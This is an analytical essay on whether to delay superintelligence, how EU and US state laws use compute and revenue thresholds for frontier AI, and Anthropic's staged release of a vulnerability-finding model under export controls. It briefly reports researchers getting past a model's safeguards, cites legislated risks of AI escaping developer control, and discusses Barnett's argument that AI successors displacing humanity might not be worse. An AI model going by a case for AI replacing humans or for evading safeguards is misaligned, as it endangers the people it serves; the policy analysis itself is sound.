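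Suppose superintelligence would add 20 years to the average life instead of 1,360. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the rule above then implies waiting until it reaches about 6%. From a starting risk of 20%, that takes almost 11 years, compared with eight months on Bostrom's original figures. The case for a short delay therefore depends heavily on very long lives being both possible and worth having.

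### Jones's model of growth and extinction

The economist Charles Jones asks a similar question about wealth. In the first model in his paper *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, but each year of use brings a 1% chance of human extinction. Jones stresses that he made up the 1%.

The answer depends on how quickly the value of extra money falls as people get richer. Economists call this the curvature of utility and measure it with γ. When γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption adds the same amount to their welfare however rich they are. When γ is 2 or more, no amount of money can raise welfare above a fixed ceiling.

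In Jones's model, AI raises growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. People should keep using it until a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption, which is the growth rate divided by the risk. Jones puts the present American figure at about 6, since a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year. How long it takes to reach 10 depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. When γ is 1, it takes 40 years, over which consumption rises 55-fold and the chance of extinction is one in three. When γ is 2, people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should not use the AI at all, because the threshold falls to 5, which is below the present figure.

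In a second model, there is a single risk of extinction at the start, and AI can also improve health. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking to get growth of 10% a year instead of the ordinary 2%. It is 35% when γ is almost 1, 4.9% when γ is 2 and 1.9% when γ is 3. If AI also halves the death rate, raising the average lifespan from 100 years to 200, these limits rise to 57%, 29% and 26.5%. For cautious people, infinite wealth would make much less difference than better health. With γ at 3 and no medical gains, it would raise the limit only to 2.6%.

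Health has this effect because extra years do not lose their value the way extra money does. For someone who cares only about her own chances, a lower risk of dying from cancer can directly offset a higher risk of dying in a catastrophe. Jones's models treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, but he notes that many people think the first is worse. They would accept less risk than he calculates.

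Both models leave out the possibility of making AI safer by waiting. In *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, Houlden (2024) added pauses to Jones's analysis. After correcting an error in his code in 2025, he found that some pause is best in certain cases.

Jones also thinks rich and poor people will reasonably disagree about how much risk to accept. An extra thousand dollars matters far more to a poor person, so people in poor countries may be more willing to accept AI's risks for the sake of growth. A pause would then burden them more than people in the countries where most frontier developers work. In SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, Jones adds that the entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. They now set the pace of development, but they may be the wrong people to decide how much risk everyone else should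 run.

### An invented example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that launching a powerful AI system today carries a 10% risk of killing everyone, and that a year's delay would reduce the risk to 9%. If the launch goes well, nobody will ever again die of disease or old age. Ada is about 30 and healthy, and her risk of dying in any given year is 0.1%. Ben is about 80, and his risk is 5%. Each wants only to live to see a successful launch.

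| | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 90% | 90% |
| Wait a year | 99.9% × 91% = 90.9% | 95% × 91% = 86.5% |
| Effect of waiting | Gains 0.9 percentage points | Loses 3.5 percentage points |

The same delay helps Ada and harms Ben, though nobody has treated them differently or favoured her way of life over his. It helps anyone whose yearly risk of death is below about 1.1% and harms everyone above that. If four-fifths of a country's people were like Ada and the rest like Ben, the delay would very slightly increase the number who survived. Ben could accept that more people would survive overall and still ask why he should be the one harmed.

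The example also shows a weakness in Bostrom's figures. He converts an average of 40 remaining years of life into a 2.5% risk of dying each year for everyone. The delay would leave anyone with that risk worse off. But 170,000 people die each day, which is 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of the world's roughly eight billion people. At that rate, the delay would save more than 20 million lives on balance. Bostrom's approximation is reasonable for a delay of decades, because people alive today will grow old. For a delay of one year, it overstates the number of deaths about threefold.

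This result depends on several assumptions. If a year of safety work achieved nothing, the delay would harm Ada too, though only slightly. If it reduced the risk to 5%, even Ben would gain. Ben's loss also depends on the AI saving him as soon as it is launched. New treatments normally take years to go through trials and reach patients, and he may not live that long. If they came too late for him, or if the AI could not cure him at all, launching now would expose him to a 10% risk with no benefit.

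The example also assumes that Ben cares only about himself. But he may have a granddaughter Ada's age and prefer to wait for her sake. Bostrom accepts this point but replies that young people also love their parents and grandparents, so such feelings may roughly cancel out.

### Counting future people and AI successors

The calculation so far counts only people alive now. If it also counts future generations, as longtermists think it should, reducing the risk from 10% to 9% could outweigh any number of deaths during a year's delay, and Ada and Ben's disagreement would barely affect the result.

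Other models suggest a similar contrast. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and concluded that people who valued only their own survival should accept even more risk.

But counting future people can also favour taking more risk. In Jones's second model, giving more weight to the future reduces the acceptable risk towards zero if AI improves only wealth. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, even for cautious people, because every later generation would also live longer. That result is hard to believe, which is a reason to be wary of relying on such calculations when they involve very large numbers of future lives.

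Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics and ethics of AI, also criticises the longtermist case for delay. An asteroid that destroyed all complex life would leave nobody to build a future, but AI systems that killed or displaced humanity might build a civilisation of their own, and its members might be conscious and live well. Someone who wants as much well-being as possible, whoever enjoys it, would then have no obvious reason to prefer a human future. Barnett concludes that the usual case for delay depends on a preference for the human species that its supporters seldom admit or defend.

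He thinks human extinction would be a disaster for everyone alive at the time, and he agrees that delay would be rational if the risk were above, say, 50%. But once the distant future is no longer decisive, he thinks the main question is whether living people should give up medical progress to reduce the risk to themselves. If the risk is below about 15%, he thinks most of them would do better to speed up AI.

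One might object that we have no idea whether such machines would be conscious or care about anything worthwhile. Barnett replies that, given the same uncertainty, their civilisation might also turn out better than ours. But this uncertainty is a reason to wait, because researchers might learn more about machine consciousness during a delay, and nobody could bring humanity back once it was extinct.

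Ada and Ben's government could therefore reach at least three answers, depending on whom it counts. If it counts only living people, it has to weigh Ada's gain against Ben's loss. If it also counts future human generations, it will probably wait, unless it accepts something like Jones's result about longer lives. If it counts AI successors as equals too, the loss of the human future matters much less, and the interests of living people matter most again. The second and third answers depend on disputed views about what makes the future valuable. The first relies only on the bare survival reason, as does Shulman and Thornley's case for much cheaper precautions, but Ada and Ben reach opposite conclusions about the delay even though both want to stay alive.

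### Uncertain cures and unchosen risks

Supporters of a pause can reply that the medical benefits are speculative. The prediction that AI could cure most major diseases within a decade comes from Amodei, whose company sells AI, and nobody has ever lived for 1,400 years. This objection is fair, but there has been no AI catastrophe either, so anyone who discounts the cures for lack of evidence has to examine the 10% risk just as strictly. Even so, the uncertainty about cures probably favours some delay. If the gains are modest, the best delay may be many years, as the calculation with 20 extra years showed.

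A pause might also harm patients less than these models imply. Bostrom himself says that specialised AI or ordinary research could produce a medical breakthrough without superintelligence, which would make a longer wait worthwhile. Amodei expects progress "will still seem fast" at the slower pace he wants. Ben's loss is the difference between the treatments he would get with and without a pause, and that difference may be small.

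The other reply is that accelerating AI imposes risks on people who haven't consented to them. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, who is 58, calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances and complains that Amodei's decisions affect his own chances of living to 65. This objection makes Bostrom's comparison with surgery look weaker, because a heart patient accepts the risk of an operation for himself, while nobody can launch superintelligence only for the people who want it. Even if Ben is willing to take a 10% chance of death, he has no right to impose it on Ada.

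Bostrom could answer that Ben did not consent to the pause either, and that he might die because of it. But many people think killing someone is worse than letting them die of a disease. On that view, a company that launches a dangerous system wrongs Ada in a way that a cautious government does not wrong Ben. That gives a government some reason to side with Ada even if the expected numbers of deaths are equal. This reason is weaker if the government forcibly stops people who are trying to save Ben, because it is then doing more than failing to rescue him.

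Most people who would lose by a pause are old or ill, and they hold all sorts of conceptions of the good, so their main complaint is that the burden is uneven. A government cannot compensate people who die waiting, but it can reduce their number. It could spend more on treating the diseases that kill people like Ben, and let doctors and researchers keep using existing models. It could also exempt specialised medical systems that pose no comparable danger, since pausing them would require Ben to give up a possible cure without making Ada any safer.

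## Size thresholds in laws on frontier AI

A government that wants to restrict only dangerous AI systems must identify them, often before anyone has tested them. Lawmakers in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have mostly used size to do this. Their laws do not name any company, country or way of life, but the main duties fall on a small number of very large developers.

### What the laws require

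The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, which Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* reproduces, regulators presume a model is in this category if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations to train it. A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as multiplying two numbers.

The three American laws set a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and define anyone who trains a model above it as a frontier developer. A frontier developer is "large", and has many more duties, if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. These definitions are almost the same in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures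 Act* (SB 315).

Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists the European duties. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives the date they start and the special rules for older models. California's law took effect at the start of 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). Davis Polk gives the effective date of New York's law.

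| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect it from cyberattack | From 2 August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations, and $500 million in revenue for the heaviest duties | Publish a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments, report critical incidents within 15 days | From 1 January 2026 |
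| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Similar to California, but report incidents within 72 hours, file a disclosure statement and share the state's administrative costs | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Similar to New York, plus a yearly independent audit | Disclosure from 1 January 2027, framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |

In all three states, a frontier developer with less revenue must still report critical incidents and publish basic facts about each model, such as its intended uses. But the fines for breaking these rules apply only to large frontier developers.

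California's legislators said they were worried about catastrophic risks from advanced AI. They defined these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The harm would have to come from a model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. The legislators also wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". New York's legislators gave the same main reason in *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), but did not mention sparing smaller companies. In Illinois, Representative Daniel Didech compared the state's law with safeguards for cars, electricity and air travel, the Daily Herald reported.

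These reasons don't depend on any particular conception of the good. The EU's reasons go well beyond survival, since its lawmakers also listed disinformation, discrimination and harm to democratic processes among the systemic risks. A political liberal could accept those as public reasons too.

### Large developers and newcomers

The findings that open the California and New York laws contain no estimate of compliance costs. Much of the cost is probably fixed, because a company has to write one safety framework however many customers it has. If compliance cost every large developer a hypothetical $5 million a year, that would be 1% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million but only 0.01% for one that takes in $50 billion. The bigger company would gain an advantage over a competitor that had just crossed the size threshold.

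The fines have a similar effect. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the smaller company's revenue and 0.002% of the larger one's. A single fine would hardly deter the companies whose models legislators worry about most.

California's legislators also noted that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily. The law may require little change from those companies, whereas a newcomer that reaches $500 million in revenue may have to hire people to write its first framework. But the law also removes the advantage of any large company that saved money by publishing nothing while its competitors paid for safety work.

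A high threshold exempts most of the industry. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) defends compute thresholds on this ground, pointing out that only a few companies can train frontier models, and only once or twice a year. But a threshold that can protect start-ups from paperwork can also protect the largest companies from medium-sized competitors.

The advantage to the largest developers is probably modest so far. According to JD Supra, the first version of New York's law defined a large developer as one that had spent over $100 million on computation to train frontier models. For a company spending that much, an extra $5 million would rarely be decisive. Illinois's yearly audit could add substantially to the cost, and licensing or mandatory safety tests could add far more.

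A developer near the line may also train a slightly smaller model to stay below it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which California's legislators cited, acknowledges that most risks vary continuously while thresholds divide developers sharply. The state laws make the change a little less abrupt. A company knows its revenue for the previous year, and in Illinois it has at least 90 days after first qualifying as large before the audit requirement applies. California also proposed a public computing cluster, CalCompute, to widen access to computing power. This could be an offsetting policy in Patten's terms, but that part of the law takes effect only if the state funds it.

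Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations today, but that analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. If the analysts are right, a threshold that legislators chose for the frontier will eventually cover many companies that are not at the frontier, though those with little revenue will still be exempt from the heaviest duties.

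### Developers who publish their models

An AI model's weights are the numerical settings that its developer adjusts during training. Some developers release open-weight models, meaning they publish the weights so that anyone can download, run and modify the models.

EU law exempts some of these developers from preparing the usual technical documentation for regulators and for businesses that build on their models. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and other details. It must still have a copyright policy and summarise its training data. Developers generally lose the exemption if they charge for the model or for technical support, and they always lose it if the model has systemic risk. The American laws have no special rule for open-weight models.

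Some duties are harder for developers who release their models' weights. A company that keeps a model on its own computers can watch for misuse and shut the model down, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. EU lawmakers recognised that compliance may be more difficult after an open-source release. The American laws are more lenient on this point, because the deadline for reporting an incident starts only when the developer learns of it, and a developer may never hear about an incident involving a downloaded copy.

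Some programmers see sharing software freely as a moral ideal and a way of life, so they could complain that these laws are not neutral in the strict sense. The complaint seems weak. The EU gives some open developers lighter duties than their competitors, and open developers who charge for their models, or whose models may be dangerous, have the same duties as everyone else. And if nobody can recall a dangerous open-weight model, it may be riskier than an equally capable model that its developer can switch off. Open developers can reply that publishing a model lets independent researchers find its faults. That benefit should count, but it hardly justifies exempting the most capable models from safety tests.

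The thresholds are less of a concern for people who adapt a published model. In California and New York, a person or company is a frontier developer only if they themselves have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations. A small company that downloads a very large model and adjusts it slightly therefore seems to be exempt from the duties, even though the model's total training compute is far above the threshold.

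### Users in countries without a developer

According to Crowell & Moring, the three state laws apply to any developer whose models are available to users in those states, which in practice means every major developer in the world. Someone in Kenya who uses an American model can therefore read the safety framework that California requires, though they neither paid nor voted for it. California's definition of catastrophic risk also counts deaths anywhere, so a model's potential to kill 60 people counts equally whether they are in Kenya or California.

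But the Kenyan government may not learn about a specific danger in time. Developers send incident reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, which can pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. Foreign governments are not on the list, and the public cannot obtain the reports under the state's records law. New York's office may share reports with "other governmental entities", which might include foreign governments.

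If a developer decided that compliance wasn't worth the trouble, it would withhold its model from Europe or the states with such laws, so the people who lost access would mostly be those who could vote to change the law. Users elsewhere would keep access but have less say over the model's safety. Their complaint is mainly about who decides, and a duty to warn foreign governments would partly address it.

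### Smaller models that are just as dangerous

A size threshold may fail the test of general applicability. If a smaller model can help someone make a biological weapon just as well as a larger one, a law that covers only the larger one leaves an equal threat unregulated.

Smaller models catch up as training methods improve. According to *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), the computation needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year, and *The Closing Window* (2026) reports estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 operations. A developer could train a second model with the same capability using a tenth of the computation about two years later at the slower rate, or less than seven months later at the faster one. The American laws would cover the first model but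 not the second.

Developers can also stay below a compute threshold in other ways. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, so that it acquires similar abilities with less computation. A developer can also let a finished model do more computation each time it answers a question, which can make it more capable without further training. *Beyond Training* (2026) therefore treats compute thresholds as a useful first screen for powerful models, but not as a way to govern what happens after training.

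The European Commission can classify a model below the computation threshold as a systemic risk if it is as capable as models above it. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model is exceptionally safe. EU lawmakers also wanted the computation count to include what is used to generate artificial training data. These rules bring the law closer to general applicability, but much depends on whether officials notice the right models.

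California's legislators wrote in their findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future, and that new legislation might then be needed. They were assuming that these models did not yet pose an equal threat, rather than ignoring one. That assumption may have been reasonable in 2025, but it will become harder to defend each year the size threshold stays the same.

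Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that regulating models by their dangerous capabilities would be worse. A developer can work out before training how much computation it will use, and an outsider may be able to check. Nobody can measure a model's dangerous capabilities until the model exists, and officials would have to test many harmless small models to find every dangerous one. Small companies would bear much of that burden, so a rule that treated equally dangerous models the same, regardless of size, could be harder on the small firms that legislators wanted to spare.

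They can also reply that governments can revise the thresholds. The European Commission must adjust its threshold as training methods and hardware improve. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, although they take effect only if the legislature enacts them.

It isn't clear, though, whether they should raise or lower the threshold. California's department has to consider whether the definition still covers models "at the frontier", and EU lawmakers defined high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. As the largest models grow, both standards are reasons to raise the threshold. But if the danger begins at a fixed level of capability, better training methods are a reason to lower it. A government that raises the threshold to keep up with the frontier may exempt last year's dangerous models while they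 become cheaper to copy.

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) makes this problem look worse. It presents a theoretical model in which the advantage of very large AI models over small ones shrinks over time, so restricting the largest would not keep frontier capabilities from spreading. In practice, the largest models could keep their lead. None of these four laws limits how much computation anyone may use, though such a limit might slow the discovery of better methods, since researchers need computation for their experiments.

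The revenue threshold is harder to defend on grounds of safety. Two developers may train equally dangerous models with the same amount of computation, but only the one with more than $500 million in revenue has to publish a safety framework. The exempt developer doesn't fit the description of a smaller company "behind the frontier", and it presumably had generous investors to fund such a model. A revenue test makes sense as a way to spare companies a burden they cannot afford, but the state could do that just as well by paying for their safety work or giving them more time.

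New York's RAISE Act exempts Empire AI, a research consortium, and academic research at accredited universities in New York, but not research at universities in other states. Academic research may be less risky than a commercial release, but being in New York does not make it safer. The exemption matters little while universities cannot afford frontier models, but it would be hard to justify if they could.

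A fairer rule might combine a low compute threshold with an inexpensive initial test. Developers above the threshold would test their models for a few dangerous capabilities, and only those whose models had them would face expensive duties, whatever their revenue. More small companies would then have to do some testing. That would be worthwhile only if their models were likely enough to be dangerous, and lawmakers do not know how likely that is.

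### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry bends a law or a regulator to its own advantage. Critics often suspect it when AI companies ask for regulation. To assess the charge, we need to ask separately whether a company supported a law, whether it gains from the law, and whether there is a good reason for the law anyway.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported Illinois's SB 315, according to the Daily Herald. Their support shows little about their motives, since a company may fear a catastrophe, want a good reputation, prefer similar rules in every state, hope to hinder its competitors, or have several of these motives at once. Groups outside the industry also pushed for these laws. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* lists the official sponsors of California's SB 53 as Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure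 AI Project, none of which develops frontier models.

Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, reports that the bill was changed after the technology industry pushed for less regulation while its sponsors wanted stronger rules. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amendment cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation (previously $10 million) and $3 million for any later one (previously $30 million). It also replaced the threshold based on spending on computation with the $500 million revenue threshold.

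The largest companies plainly gain from lower fines, but it is less clear that they gain from the thresholds. A company that wanted to crush start-ups would be unlikely to choose a law that exempts most of them, though it might welcome one that burdens a competitor with $600 million in revenue. Illinois legislators have also considered a bill that would benefit frontier developers much more directly. SB 3444, summarised in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would protect them from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they published safety and transparency documents. SB 315 shows that legislators can require such documents without giving developers that protection.

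A company that profits from a law may still be supporting a good one. Sprinkler manufacturers profit from fire regulations, but the regulations may still save lives. So the reason for each provision needs its own assessment. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul said New York's original bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". That is a neutral reason for clearer definitions, and matching California's law also saves companies from following two sets of rules. But a lack of specificity is a poor reason for cutting the fines by 90%, since a large fine can be as specific as a small one.

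The final version also left out distilled models. The original version had covered them if the computation cost more than $5 million, according to JD Supra. Leaving them out makes the law simpler and helps both small companies that distil other people's models and large ones that distil their own. But a distilled model may be nearly as dangerous as the model it was distilled from, so legislators who wanted to prevent a catastrophe would need a better reason than simplicity to exclude it.

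## Restricted access to Claude Mythos

The laws on frontier AI mostly require developers to test their models and report what they find. Developers still decide who may use a dangerous model. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced that it had trained a model too dangerous for general release and would offer it to a few dozen organisations. The model, Claude Mythos Preview, is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Organisations with access could use it to find and repair flaws in their own systems, while everyone else had to wait.

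### Project Glasswing

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can use, for example, to steal data or shut down a system. Serious ones can survive for years because few people have the skill to find them. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, Mythos Preview was better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It had already found thousands of serious ones, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years and some in every major operating system and web browser.

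Anthropic withheld the model because the skill that helps a defender repair a program also helps an attacker break into it. The company did not yet have safeguards that could reliably block the dangerous uses. It also expected similar capabilities to spread soon, perhaps to people who would not handle them safely, and it wanted the maintainers of important software to have a head start.

Project Glasswing gave access to Claude Mythos to eleven launch partners, all based in the United States: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software.

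Many other organisations wanted access, and Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes them lobbying Anthropic for two months. On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would admit about 150 more organisations, in more than 15 countries, once they had met its security requirements. The new members included suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

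Anthropic declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). But Business Today (2026) lists India among the countries. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) also cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had received access.

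### Eighteen days of export controls

On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described it as safe for general use. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with fewer safeguards, and only a few Glasswing partners could use it.

Three days later the U.S. Department of Commerce used its export control powers to order Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either version. Under American export rules, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology can count as an export, called a deemed export, even if the foreigner lives in the United States. The order therefore covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both versions for everybody. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note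 *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models.

The government's letter gave no details of its concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several vulnerabilities. Anthropic tested weaker models, including some from other companies, and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities. It argued that if the government recalled every model with such a minor weakness, hardly anyone could release a new one. Anthropic benefits from this conclusion, although it reports that researchers at a Commerce Department testing centre also considered its safeguards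 extremely strong.

The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5. The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) reports that there were more than 100. On 30 June the government withdrew the controls, telling Anthropic in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) that it no longer needed a licence to export either version. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them. Anthropic had also trained a new filter, which blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases but interrupts harmless programming work more often.

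Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic's foreign partners had to wait longer for Mythos 5 because the company was still discussing their access with the government.

### The rules since October

On 6 October Anthropic opened Mythos to many more people through its Cyber Verification Program, which has three levels of access. The table follows the December version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

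| Tier | Who may apply | What they may do | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Defensive work, such as responding to attacks and checking reported flaws | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Organisations only | Simulate attacks on systems, with permission | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Organisations only | Run high-risk tests on critical systems such as power grids, with permission | Up to 25 |

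A freelance researcher with a passport and a paid account can now apply for the lowest tier, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. The second tier requires more evidence, such as professional certificates or a record of published security work. Anthropic and the U.S. government jointly review every application for the top tier. Existing Glasswing members moved into the top tier and did not need new approval for current models.

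Access has also become cheaper. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a price for the newest version that is about a third of what Anthropic set for Mythos Preview in April.

### Who gained from the head start

Staged access can protect people who never use the model, because many organisations run the same software. A hospital in Kenya may run the same operating system as a bank in New York. If a Glasswing partner finds and fixes a flaw in that system, the hospital gets the fix with its next update. A few dozen well-chosen organisations could therefore make software safer for most of the world.

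But the hospital may keep its patients' records in a program that a local firm wrote for it, and no partner is likely to look for flaws there. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two banks each depend on software with 1,000 undiscovered flaws, 600 in shared programs and 400 in their own, and that only one bank has access to Mythos. The partners repair the shared programs for both banks, but only the bank with access can find and repair its other 400 flaws. When attackers obtain a comparable model, the other bank will still have 400 flaws for them to find.

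Whether that bank has lost anything depends on what its position is compared with. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April, attackers could have started looking for all 1,000 flaws at once, so the bank is probably better off than it would have been. It is worse off than if Anthropic had given it access. Compared with a world without Mythos, it has fewer flaws, but attackers may target it more now that the other bank is harder to break into. Repairs to shared programs can also harm the bank if it is slow to install them, because publishing a repair alerts attackers to the flaw in older copies.

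Some of the unevenness is commercial. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and a smaller competitor without Mythos might lose customers to them. OpenAI vets its users in a similar way and has the same kind of influence over the industry.

Even equal access would not give everyone equal protection. Anthropic thinks the main difficulty is now verifying and repairing flaws fast enough, rather than finding them. According to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026), some partners reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, but Anthropic has not published how severe they were or how many the partners have repaired. The consulting firm Booz Allen said that one analyst with Mythos Preview reviewed eight working systems in 12 days, a job that used to take a larger team several months. A hospital with no analyst would gain much less from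 the model. General release might therefore also have helped rich organisations more than poor ones.

In August Anthropic started to share the model's output more widely than the model itself. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes how customers can use a security product that runs Mythos 5 in the background and returns only a warning or a suggested repair. Anthropic considers this much safer than direct access because customers cannot ask the model to plan an attack. Anthropic also set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that secure open-source software.

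These measures resemble Patten's offsetting policies because they help some of the people the original restriction left out. They also show that a developer can restrict a dangerous model without restricting all its benefits. But they don't help everyone. Anthropic's scanning product, for instance, is only available to customers on its plan for large organisations.

### Were the reasons neutral?

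Preventing criminals from shutting down hospitals is about as neutral a reason as preventing fires. Anthropic did not claim that Mythos could cause human extinction, so its reason is more modest than the ones in the public statements. But developers may well use the same approach for models that could do far more damage. Anthropic already requires life scientists to go through a separate vetting programme before they can use Mythos 5.2's advanced biology capabilities.

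Anthropic gave a second reason for cooperating with the government, writing that the new capabilities were "another reason why the US and its allies must maintain a decisive lead". This reason doesn't rely on the superiority of any conception of the good, so it passes Arneson's test, but many people outside the alliance cannot share it. A Brazilian engineer can accept that hospitals should be safe from criminals, but she may not see why that requires an American lead. If the answer is that democracies can be trusted with powerful AI, she can point out that Brazil is a democracy too.

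The Commerce Department's reason is harder to assess. If officials feared that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards, nationality was a poor way to decide whom to exclude, because an American criminal could use the same technique as a foreign one. The order also excluded people very unlikely to misuse the model. According to HeadTopics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*, the order barred Australian security agencies, and Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, thinks the United States should not have withheld Mythos from its intelligence partners.

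A nationality rule makes more sense if officials feared that a hostile government would get the model. But the rule was still much too broad, since it treated Australians the same as Russians. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a vaguer explanation when the controls ended. Fortune (2026) reports that he said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable had "alignment" with U.S. interests.

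Anyone who takes the false neutrality objection seriously will also wonder about hidden aims. Anthropic had asked the military not to use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In February, after a long dispute over these limits, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Defense Department moved to label it a supply-chain risk. *US Federal Government And Anthropic* (Harris and Cho) reports that one court blocked a key designation on constitutional and procedural grounds, while an appeals court upheld another.

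Given this history, the June order may have been partly a punishment, especially since other companies' models could find the same flaws. But the government withdrew the order after 18 days, and officials had been working with Anthropic on AI security for weeks beforehand. Retaliation would be an abuse of power even if the officials took no view about how anyone should live.

### Importance, alliance or commerce

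Anthropic says it chose its partners because an attack on their software could do enormous damage. It might also have favoured America's allies, or its own best customers. We often can't tell from a partner's name alone which of these reasons applied. Microsoft's software, for example, runs all over the world, but Microsoft is also American and sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service.

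Partners that fit only one explanation are better evidence. The Linux Foundation supports software that a huge number of computers depend on, and Anthropic gave money to security projects through it, so commerce is a poor explanation for its inclusion. Google's AI models compete with Anthropic's, and a company that cared only about sales might have kept Mythos from a rival. ENISA is a harder case. It mainly advises governments and companies, so it probably doesn't maintain much software of its own. Its access may have been a diplomatic gesture, but it could also be important because it helps others respond to attacks.

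The choice of countries somewhat supports the alliance explanation. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* reproduces a list of 14 countries from the June expansion and describes them as friendly to the United States. Most are American military allies, though India and Switzerland are not. New Zealand, which is on the list, has only about five million people, so an attack on an organisation there could affect 100 million only if people abroad rely on its software. Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria, which are not on the list, each have more than 200 million people, so an attack on a national payment system in any of them could affect 100 million even if it had no foreign users. However, the list may be incomplete.

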